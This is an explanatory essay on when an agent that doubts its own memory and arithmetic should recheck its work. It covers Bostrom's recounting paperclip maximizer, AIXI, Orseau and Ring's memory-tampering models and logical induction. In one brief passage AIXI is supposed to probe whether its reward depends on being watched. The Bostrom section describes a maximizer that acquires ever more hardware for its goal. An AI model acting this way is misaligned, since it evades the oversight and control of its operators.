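# Can an Agent Trust Its Own Memory, Counting and Reasoning? Self-Doubt as a Reason for Repeated Verification

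## Why would an agent that has finished its task count again?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program that runs a factory. An agent that has finished a task usually has some evidence that it has finished, such as a tally in memory or the result of a calculation. That evidence can be misleading, so the agent may check. A check is any act meant to test a result the agent has already reached, such as a recount, a rederivation or a test by another method. An agent that checks has to decide when to stop, as accountants and proofreaders do. The decision is harder when the agent doubts its own memory and reasoning, because it needs both to check.

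In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make at least one million paperclips. A sensible agent never becomes wholly certain that it has succeeded, so on Bostrom's account the AI keeps making clips in case it has somehow fallen short. Asking for exactly one million would make every extra clip a failure, but Bostrom replies that the AI would then stop manufacturing and start checking. It could count the clips again and again, inspect each one repeatedly for defects, and build more and more computing hardware to think harder about whether it has overlooked some obscure way of failing. It may never be able to rule out that its memories are false, or that it "merely hallucinated" the whole production run, so Bostrom concludes that it might never see halting as the better choice.

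A looser target does not help, since an AI told to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips cannot be certain it has done so either. Bostrom also considers an AI that accepts any plan with a 95 percent chance of success. He objects that the first such plan it finds might be monstrous, which is a separate problem from recounting. The recounting argument applies to agents that maximise.

What they maximise is expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the sum, over the outcomes $o$ that might follow, of the agent's credence in each outcome times its utility:

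$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

A simple utility function for the paperclip AI is 1 if exactly one million good clips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility then equals its credence that the goal will be fulfilled. The function gives no weight to electricity, time or the state of the planet.

Counting again raises the agent's expected utility by giving it a chance to act on bad news, by adding a missing clip or replacing a bent one. The recount alone does not make success more likely, because it does not change the clips in the pile. Nor can a coherent agent expect a recount to raise its confidence on average, since a good chance of slightly better news balances a small chance of much worse news. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips that spends spare resources on testing whether it has made them and fixing any problems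 it finds. The paper also gives the standard measure, the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. Information that will never change a decision has no value by this measure. If the clips have left on a lorry and nobody can recall them, the agent has no reason of this kind to recount, however unsure it is.

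### Record, count and inference

An agent has reason to count again only if it can make mistakes, and much of the theory of rational choice leaves that possibility out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the gap with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and he can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game will respond to a given sequence of buttons. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it in her head, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

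Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". They are also called Cartesian agents, after Descartes, who separated mind from matter. A Cartesian agent is an idealised agent whose thinking happens outside its environment, where nothing in the environment can damage it. An embedded agent, such as Emmy, is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so its memory and computation can fail. All real computers and brains are embedded. A Cartesian agent might look at the pile of clips twice, but its model of the world doesn't include the possibility that it added up wrongly.

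An embedded agent's self-doubt is its credence that its own record, count or inference is wrong. Suppose the tally stored in its memory reads 1,000,000 paperclips. A faulty memory chip may have changed a digit, or the entry may describe clips that never existed, which is Bostrom's case of the false memory. The count takes a million easy steps, and at any of them the agent may skip a clip or count it twice. The agent might instead infer the total by dividing the weight of the whole pile by the weight of one clip, or by reasoning that its counting program is correct and so the output must be right. Even a short inference can fail completely, because one wrong formula ruins it however carefully the agent does the arithmetic.

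These need separate checks. Reading the stored number a second time does nothing to test the counting that produced it. A flawless recount by a program that takes staples for paperclips gives the same wrong total as before. (Bostrom's passage also leans on uncertain perceptual evidence, but a Cartesian agent has to live with doubtful sensors and a doubtful outside world too, and the case for recounting survives without them.)

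### The price of one more check

An agent should make one more check when

$$q\,V > c + s\,H$$

where $q$ is the chance that the check finds and repairs a real error, $V$ is what the repair is worth, $c$ is the cost of the check, $s$ is the chance that the check spoils a result that was correct, and $H$ is the harm if it does.

Most of this rule already appears in the mathematics of proofreading. The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* considers a document with an unknown number of misprints, where each reading costs $c_1$ and each misprint that survives costs $c_2$. The proofreader stops as soon as the expected number of misprints found by the next reading is no greater than $c_1/c_2$. This rule is optimal whenever that expected number can only fall from one reading to the next. In the simplest version, the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ (the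 usual model for rare, scattered events), and every reading catches each remaining misprint with the same probability $p$. After $n$ readings, the next one should find $\lambda p(1-p)^n$ misprints on average. This figure does not depend on what the earlier readings found, so the proofreader can choose the number of readings before opening the document. If ten misprints are expected, each reading has a 50% chance of catching each one, and a surviving misprint costs ten times as much as a reading, the proofreader should stop after six readings.

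The proofreading model has no counterpart to $s\,H$, the risk of spoiling a correct result. That is reasonable for misprints, since a reader who spots "hte" knows which spelling is right. But when a recount disagrees with the first count, the agent can't tell from the disagreement alone which count is right.

An invented example shows how much this matters. An AI counts paperclips as they come off the line and halts the line at one million. At each clip it has a chance of one in a billion of skipping the clip or counting it twice. The chance of at least one slip in the whole count is

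$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

so an agent that is almost perfect at every step should still have a self-doubt of about 1 in 1,000 about the total. Let a correct pile be worth 10,000 dollars to it and a wrong pile nothing, and let a recount cost ten cents.

Say the recount gives 999,999. The two counts are equally reliable, so without other evidence each is equally likely to be wrong. If the agent believes the newer count and adds or removes clips to match, it will repair a wrong pile about once in a thousand recounts and spoil a correct one about as often. The repairs and the new errors cancel out, so the agent gains nothing for the ten cents it spent. Bostrom's point that the value of information is never negative holds for an agent that weighs new evidence correctly, which this one does not.

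The agent can fix this by counting a third time whenever two counts disagree and going with the majority. The counts disagree only about twice in a thousand recounts, so the third count adds almost nothing to the average cost, and it lets the agent correct nearly all of the first count's errors. The recount, which costs ten cents, is then worth about ten dollars (0.001 times $10,000).

An agent can undervalue a check if it looks only one step ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which a statistician pays for each observation while estimating the rate of a rare event. For one choice of numbers, looking either one or two observations ahead leads the statistician to take none at all. It would be better to take one observation and, only if an event occurs in it, take forty more. A recount is useful in the same way, because a surprising result would change what the agent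 does next.

### When the counting stops

Now suppose the recount agrees with the first count. The total can then be wrong only if both counts slipped to the same number. If slips are independent, the chance of this is at most about one in a million, and one millionth of 10,000 dollars is one cent. No plan of further checking can gain more than that cent, because the most it could do is remove all the remaining doubt. Any such plan costs at least ten cents, the price of its first recount, so the agent should halt.

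The same reasoning works at any price. An agent whose self-doubt is $d$ should halt once $d\,V \le c$. In the example, each agreeing recount divides $d$ by at least a thousand, so $d\,V$ falls very fast. If a recount costs a billionth of a cent instead of ten cents, the agent halts after at most four agreeing recounts instead of one. Each thousandfold drop in price adds at most one more recount. A price near zero is therefore enough to make Bostrom's agent recount a few more times than a sensible person would, but the agent will recount forever only if the price is exactly zero or keeps falling as fast as the benefit does.

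Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the agent with 32 paperclips would test and retest "if there were no relevant cost", and only so long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He grants that the returns to further tests diminish steeply, but suggests that the effort required might fall too, because with mature technology each additional resource takes less effort to acquire than the last. An agent might therefore go on improving its safeguards indefinitely. He argues in another note that discounting the future would not stop it, since discounting shrinks the later effort by the same factor as the later benefits. This may be right about colonising space, which he is discussing there. But for the million clips, each recount would have to use a thousandth of the resources of the one before, without end, and it is hard to see what physical process could do that.

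Bostrom has a better defence, which is that the ten cents do not belong in the calculation. They matter only to an agent that cares about money, and an agent with the bare utility function above cares only about the pile. Even a recount that used a continent's electricity would not lower its utility. Humans do not get stuck in this way largely because they have other aims, and every hour of recounting takes time from those. A time limit also works, because if the order is for a million clips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can help. *Superintelligence 12*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, makes the related point that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should make it less worthwhile for an agent to invest in infrastructure or in its own intelligence.

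A single-minded agent with no deadline still faces $s\,H$. To recount a million clips, it has to handle them, or at least run machinery near them. Suppose each recount carries a one-in-ten-million chance of bending or losing a clip without the agent noticing. After two agreeing recounts, the remaining doubt is at most one in a billion, and a third recount would do more harm than good. Bostrom's conclusion holds only for an agent with one aim, no deadline, and a way of checking whose risk to the pile shrinks at least as fast as the doubt. This class is narrower than "sensible Bayesian agent" suggests, but it may not be empty, since a superintelligence might check by pure thought, on hardware far from the clips. Bostrom says only that people convince themselves too easily that they have avoided the failure, not that it is unavoidable.

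The weakest part of the example is how fast doubt falls, because it assumes that a recount would very probably expose any slip in the first count. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, objected to the same assumption about misprints. Anyone can see that "adn" is wrong, but a wrong cross-reference to an equation can survive many readings. The early readings catch the easy errors, so most of those left are hard to detect. Tierney compared the number of errors actually left with the number that a proofreader would predict from the average chance of detection alone. With an average of 0.9 and a spread that he thought plausible, about 22 times as many errors remained after four readings as the simple formula predicts. That figure overstates his case, because he gives the spread as a standard deviation of 0.05, but the distribution he used has one of about 0.10. At 0.05 the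 factor is closer to 3. Whatever the numbers, if some errors are harder to detect than others, an agent that ignores the difference ends up too confident.

### Three senses of "bounded"

Whether an agent's self-doubt is bounded can mean several things, and the million clips are enough to pull them apart.

One sense concerns belief. The figure of 1 in 1,000 rests on a slip rate of one in a billion per clip, which the agent got from its own records and reasoning. It may doubt those as well, and then doubt its estimate of how doubtful they are. Self-doubt is bounded in this sense if such reflection leaves some belief the agent can act on, and unbounded if each further layer of doubt weakens the agent's beliefs until none remain.

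If an agent's counting mistakes are independent, the chance that its total is wrong approaches zero as more recounts agree. But suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the counting program has a bug that makes it count two clips stuck together as one. Every recount would share this fault, so the chance of a wrong total would never fall below 1 in 100,000. This is the error floor, the chance of error that remains however often the agent repeats the same kind of check.

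The last sense concerns effort, meaning whether the total amount of checking is finite. In the example, a fixed positive penalty per check makes it finite. The total may still be large if the agent places an enormous value on the result or the penalty is very small.

An agent can be bounded in one of these senses and not in another. The agent that pays ten cents makes a finite effort and accepts an error of up to one in a million. If recounts are free and independent, its error approaches zero, but it never stops counting. If recounts are free but the agent has the bug, it may count forever for smaller and smaller gains without its doubt ever falling below 1 in 100,000.

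## Can an agent's model of the world include its own malfunction?

An agent can doubt its own count only if it considers the possibility that the count is wrong. AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, does not consider this possibility. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He says its main drawback is that it is uncomputable, so no real machine could run it exactly.

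AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. Its history is the complete list of past actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. AIXI doesn't know what sort of environment produces the percepts, so it considers every computable rule for turning actions into percepts, including rules that involve chance. Each rule $\nu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that rule. A rule that takes ten more bits to write down therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The weighted sum of all the rules is AIXI's model of the world:

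$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ under the rule $\nu$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. A rule that predicts the percepts badly loses its share of the mixture. AIXI then looks ahead to some last cycle $m$ and chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)$$

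The sums average over possible future percepts, and each "max" represents AIXI choosing the best action after seeing the earlier percepts.

The AIXI formula implies perfect memory, because past actions and percepts enter it as facts and no term gives the probability that, say, percept 412 differed from its record. It also implies faultless computation, because its sums and maxima have their exact values. This includes the future maxima, so AIXI plans on the assumption that it will still calculate correctly later. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because its policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

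If AIXI were in charge of the million paperclips, it could doubt its camera or even the whole factory, as any Cartesian agent can, because some of its rules describe faulty cameras and illusory factories. It might count again for that reason. But it couldn't suspect that it never had the percepts it remembers, or that it added them up wrongly, so its self-doubt about the total would be exactly zero. Bostrom's worry about an AI that cannot rule out false memories therefore applies to a different kind of agent.

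### The anvil problem

The best-known complaint about AIXI, called the anvil problem, concerns destruction rather than error. *The Problem with AIXI* (Rob Bensinger, 2014) develops it from arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the example, a robot that runs AIXI has an anvil within reach. AIXI models the robot's head as one more object and expects another percept to follow if the head is smashed. If the camera lens has been gritty lately, the robot might expect a clearer view with the camera out of the way, so it may drop the anvil on its own head to see what happens.

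*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender of AIXI named Xia, argues that adding rules under which the percepts stop would not solve this. For any rule that fits the past and then stops, a shorter rule fits the past equally well and carries on. AIXI has never seen its percepts stop, so it has no evidence that favours the longer rule. Xia replies that an inductor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well predict 2 and then zeros for ever. Bensinger answers that the percepts of a robot on the edge of a cliff will not form such a tidy countdown.

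He goes too far in claiming that AIXI implicitly knows it cannot die. As Wyeth and Hutter note, the mathematics allows the probabilities of the next percept to add up to less than one, because the interaction may end. AIXI can therefore assign some probability to an ending, but it has little chance to learn when one is coming. False memories are a harder problem, because the formula has no similar way to represent them.

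Bensinger calls the wider problem naturalized induction. The discussion under his earlier post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* explains it as the problem of giving an AI reasonable starting beliefs, given that the AI is a physical process like any other. He suggests such an agent would need bridge hypotheses, uncertain beliefs about how its inner states correspond to physical events. An agent with bridge hypotheses could consider whether the "4" in its memory matches the bits on the chip, or whether the bits match anything that happened. AIXI equates its experiences with the output of some program and cannot revise that assumption. Bensinger has Xia complain that "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm", and he offers no worked-out method.

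### Can it learn about its faults from experience?

Xia's best reply is that AIXI could learn about its own hardware the same way it learns about anything else. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a scanner that reports the states of the machine's transistors as percepts. It also describes training on small, safe faults, such as a magnet on a fuse that slows the right arm.

An agent's model of the world can include many of its own faults. If a worn motor sends the arm left one time in a hundred when the command was "right", that is a computable rule from actions to percepts, so AIXI's hypotheses include it from the start. AIXI can model faulty sensors just as easily, and even some memory faults. A commenter on *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* observes that one can treat memory as part of the environment by giving the agent actions for reading and writing. AIXI could then keep its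 tally on a disk, learn that the disk sometimes corrupts an entry, and read every entry twice.

But the same commenter adds that the agent still needs some memory of its own to hold what it has just read. AIXI discovers that the disk is faulty by comparing the disk's contents with its own history, but nothing tests that history.

The problem arises when a physical machine runs an approximation of AIXI, because its history is then a log on a chip. Suppose the machine decides to put a clip in the box, but the motor misfires. The log doesn't match what the camera shows, and the machine can learn from the mismatch. Now suppose a fault corrupts the decision itself, so the machine decides to leave the clip on the belt and logs that decision. The log matches what the camera shows, so the machine has no percept from which to learn that a correct calculation would have led to a different decision.

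The fault could also be in the log. Say it shows a million clips when the camera saw 999,999, and the scales later show one clip fewer than the log. An embedded agent would suspect a thief, the scales and its own record. The AIXI machine can only consider explanations in which the record is right. If this happened often enough, it might learn to predict the shortfall quite well and add clips to make up for it. But its attempts to prevent the shortfall would fail, because it would buy locks instead of a better memory chip.

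The scanner doesn't change this. It adds another column to the same log, and AIXI can predict the scanner's readings perfectly while still assuming that its future actions will follow from its present memories. Bensinger points out that training covers only the hazards programmers foresee, and that punishing memory tampering teaches little if the tampering erases the lesson. If trainers rewarded AIXI directly for recounting, it would recount as often as the reward encouraged, regardless of how often the chip erred. As a good Bayesian, it would also test whether the reward depended on being watched.

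A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* objects that if a naturalized reasoner is a computer program, AIXI already has it among its hypotheses and should come to rely on it if it predicts better. Bensinger answers that a program gains weight only by predicting percepts better than its rivals, and that shorter programs can match the naturalized reasoner's record so far while disagreeing with it about damage to the machine. AIXI is therefore not guaranteed to rely on the right program, though it still might.

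Another commenter, itaibn0, imagines AIXI running on several machines that share data. It could watch one machine after another be destroyed and learn that it can no longer see or act in those places, which looks like a way to learn about death. Bensinger concedes in the same thread that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrives at a conception of death. Whether AIXI can learn about its own destruction is therefore still an open question. The example doesn't show how AIXI could learn about errors in its memory, because the machines share one history and AIXI trusts it completely.

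### Letting the environment rewrite the memory

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* changed the model so that the agent's record could be false. The environment gives the agent its entire memory at every step and may alter it first, but cannot change the agent's code. The paper begins with agents that, like AIXI, assume their memory is true.

Orseau and Ring's first theorem is that an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is fake. A deterministic agent can go through the recorded observations, work out what it would have done at each point, and compare that with the recorded actions. Any mismatch proves tampering. This check works only if the agent's code is unchanged and its present calculation is correct. They note that if the environment could also alter the code, the agent could no longer run the check, because its earlier code may have been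 different.

The second theorem shows that the number of alterations the check misses can grow in proportion to time. Suppose the memory grows by ten steps, the last five are deleted, the last remaining observation is changed, and the cycle repeats. Every recorded action still fits the agent's policy, so the agent finds nothing wrong. A reliable clock would expose this tampering, because the memory would be too short. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a clock would not protect a reward-maximiser such as AIXI. In some environments AIXI stops exploring and settles into a habit. An environment that can predict the habit can write a false past and fill in the actions AIXI would have taken in it. It could then switch at every step between a past of all zeros and a past of all ones, and AIXI would accept both.

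A knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to rule out wrong hypotheses as fast as it can, does better. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can keep predicting such an agent's actions, so none can forge its memory more than a finite number of times without the agent being able to tell. They admit a gap in the argument, since a simple transformation might let an environment turn a true history into a consistent false one.

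These results concern a forger with unlimited skill. A stray fault on a chip doesn't compute a consistent false past, so the replay check should catch a good share of ordinary corruption. But it misses any change that wouldn't have affected the agent's actions. If a staple went past and the log now shows a clip, and the agent would have let both pass, the replay check won't detect the change, and a count of clips based on the log will be wrong.

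Their third theorem concerns an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state until the agent does something different from what it did in its second step. A deterministic agent always responds to the same memory in the same way, so it never escapes and earns nothing. An agent that picks its actions at random earns a reward whenever it breaks the pattern. (Orseau and Ring give its average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. By their own definition it should be $1-1/|A|$, which is the same only when there are two actions, but the theorem holds either way.)

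They then turn to agents that know their memory may be false. Such an agent doesn't know its past or even what time it is. To choose an action it has to predict what it will do next, but its next self won't know what came before either, and will have to consider every past that could have led to its memory. This leads to a regress. Orseau and Ring cut it off by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely. The probability of finding oneself with memory $m$ is then

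$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_t\gamma_t\,\frac{N_q(t,m)}{|A|^t}$$

where $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $N_q(t,m)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ produces the memory $m$, $\gamma_t$ is a discount that gives later times less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discounts.

In one of their examples, the memory is a random-looking string of $L$ bits. It might be a faithful log of the agent's own actions, each a 0 or a 1, or the environment might print this same string at every step whatever the agent does. The faithful log has a probability of about $2^{-L}$, because only one action sequence in $2^L$ produces it. The environment that always prints the string also has a probability of about $2^{-L}$, because its program has to contain the string. But the faithful log matches the string only at step $L$, so the discount penalizes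 it further, while the environment's output matches at every step. With a steep discount, an agent that used this formula would trust its memory less as the memory grew longer.

A gentler discount shrinks the penalty, but the designer chooses the discount. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities. If they are right, even unlimited computing power would not settle how much an agent should doubt its own record.

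### When the environment also runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the remaining protections in two stages. The first lets the environment rewrite the agent's code as well as its memory, while a separate, infinitely powerful device still does the calculating. No reward-seeking agent here does at least as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

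In the final stage the separate device goes too, and the environment computes the agent. The agent is now a pattern of bits in the world, and the value of its career so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time $t$, $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns its earlier states into that one, and $u$ is the utility function. AIXI's formula has a "max" at every step, but this one has none, because the agent makes no choices apart from what the world computes. Only the designers choose, by picking the best starting program up to some maximum length. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells with a "heart" that must keep its pattern, and stray moving shapes can destroy it.

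In this model, a miscalculation is just one of the changes that $\rho$ allows, and a program's score already reflects every bit the world might flip in it. If recounting fixes enough errors to justify the extra work in worlds like ours, programs that recount will score higher, and the best program will check as much as is worthwhile, whether or not it has anything like self-doubt.

But someone has to know $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring say that "we greatly lack insight" into it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework gives no way to work out $\rho$, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The framework doesn't help an agent in the middle of a count, because it defines the right amount of checking without giving the agent a way to find it.

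Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied a case in which the agent uses formal logic to reason about later versions of itself. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), faulty reasoning in simple designs can let the agent put off an important task forever.

### Predicting one's own actions

Demski and Garrabrant connect AIXI's problems to realizability, the assumption that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning rely on this assumption. AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

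One repair is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. Researchers at MIRI did this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle. An agent with such an oracle can include among its hypotheses a world that contains the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, partly because a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. They think its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

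The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, and say that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They tested it in about the simplest possible environment, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and gets back the number it pressed. For some sequences of presses, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero, while for ordinary AIXI it never falls below some fixed positive number. This happens because each action changes the weights of the hypotheses, so a program that is good at guessing the presses can gain weight even if it is bad at predicting the percepts.

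The result requires an adversary to choose the presses, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is unknown whether this extends to environments that involve chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute to belong to the class of processes it uses as hypotheses, so its model of the world may still not include itself.

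Joint AIXI can at least expect to make mistakes in its actions. One of its hypotheses might be that it presses the wrong button one time in a thousand. But it still takes its history as given and has exact values for its sums, so it has no more reason than AIXI to recount the clips.

In the discussion under *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, one commenter argues that updateless decision theory already deals with these problems. On this theory, the agent identifies itself with an abstract algorithm and works out what each possible output would lead to in each possible universe. A robot is then a physical object, and the agent can be unsure whether it is carrying out the algorithm faithfully, just as someone can be unsure whether a computer is really searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem.

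This gives malfunction a natural place in the agent's model, but the agent then needs probabilities for what algorithms, including its own, will output before it has run them. Another participant in the discussion replies that nobody yet has the "math intuition module" that would supply those probabilities.

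## How can a reasoner be unsure of what it could compute?

Standard probability theory does not allow an agent to be unsure of what a known calculation will output. Under the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. The second axiom rules out this uncertainty because it applies to every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved.

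Suppose the paperclip agent has packed its clips into 10,000 boxes of different sizes and written down the number in each. If those numbers add up to one million, then "if the axioms of arithmetic hold, these numbers add up to 1,000,000" is a logical truth and has probability 1. An agent that is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of the right total before it has added anything. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

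A logically omniscient agent has no reason to redo a sum. In the rule for one more check, $q\,V > c + s\,H$, the chance $q$ of finding an error in the arithmetic is zero, so recalculating isn't worth it even if it used no resources. The agent may still look inside the boxes, since it can be unsure how many clips they hold.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons someone might know a computer's program but not its output. The output may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case thinking harder won't help. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of $\pi$ is odd or even, and they haven't had time to do the same. This second kind of doubt, called logical uncertainty, is about what follows from what one already knows, and more computation could settle it. An agent's self-doubt about its arithmetic is largely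 of this kind.

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent whose credences break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which it loses money whatever happens. But Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. If the boxes do add up to a million and the agent's credence in this is 0.999, a bookmaker who has done the sum can pay the agent 99.9 cents for a bet that is certain to pay a dollar. It seems harsh to call the agent irrational for selling that bet, since it only ran out of time to do the sum.

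### Two ways to loosen the axioms

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule, that a person must give probability 1 to a logical truth only once they know it is one. The betting argument then supports only the claim that a rational agent should be safe from a bookmaker who knows no more than it does. The agent may still lose to a bookmaker who has done more arithmetic.

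Hacking's rule lets the paperclip agent have a credence of 0.999 in its total before it finishes the sum, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.999 to 0.4. It is also little help to an agent that has finished the sum and wonders whether to recount. Once the agent knows the total, its credence has to be 1 again, and an agent that has made a slip in the addition will usually feel just as sure that it knows.

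Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) assigns probabilities over a limited stock of sentences, and requires them to fit together only as far as the reasoner's limited powers of deduction can connect those sentences. If the stock contains the 10,000 box numbers and the claim that they add up to a million, but none of the running totals in between, the agent's credence in the claim doesn't have to be 0 or 1. As the agent works out the running totals, it adds them to the stock, and its credence has to change. A probability on this account is relative to how much thinking the agent has done. This is a sensible description of a half-finished sum, but like Hacking's rule it mostly limits which credences can go together and leaves their values open.

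### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues also wanted a standard for the values of the probabilities. They describe a reasoner who writes down probabilities in a large spreadsheet, with a row for every sentence of some formal language and a column for each day. One of their example sentences has the form "1+1+…+1 is even", with too many ones to count at a glance. A slow deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds newly proved theorems to a list. The reasoner should give high probabilities to these theorems before the process proves them.

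"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day $n$ means a credence of 75 percent that day. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its listed prices. A trader is a rule for placing orders based on the day and the prices so far.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process proves the sentence, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The most it could have lost was 50 cents for each day before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market.

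To make this exact, they need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. Call a way of marking every sentence true or false a world. On day $n$, the worlds $\mathbb{W}$ still in play are those that agree with the set $D_n$ of theorems proved so far and handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly. If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives, then the possible values of all its holdings are

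$$\Bigl\{\mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ agrees with }D_n\Bigr\}$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. A trader runs in polynomial time if its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. This requirement is weaker than immunity to every Dutch book, because it ignores bookmakers who need too much computing to find the winning bets.

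A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares each in two sentences, one at 20 cents and the other at 30, for five dollars in all. If the deductive process then proves that at least one is true, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world, even if neither sentence is ever proved. So traders can also profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other.

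A trader's orders must also change continuously as prices change. Without this condition, some sentences would have no workable price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise will profit at any price. A continuous trader that goes from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

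Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm works through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one each day. It gives each trader a range of budgets and combines them all into one large trader, with smaller weights for those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large one could too.

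### What the prices have to do

The first consequence is that every price settles to a limit. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, theorems cost a dollar, sentences that the theory refutes cost nothing, and the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. The paperclip agent's doubt about the sum of its boxes would therefore eventually disappear, as it would for anyone who finished adding.

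Prices also pick up patterns long before the proofs arrive. Take a slow program that only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose nobody can prove this in general. For each particular input $n$, running the program would prove it, but the run might take longer than the age of the universe. If $\phi_n$ is the sentence that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\to 1$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the price on day $n$. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however hard they are to prove. If the prices kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least ten cents and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

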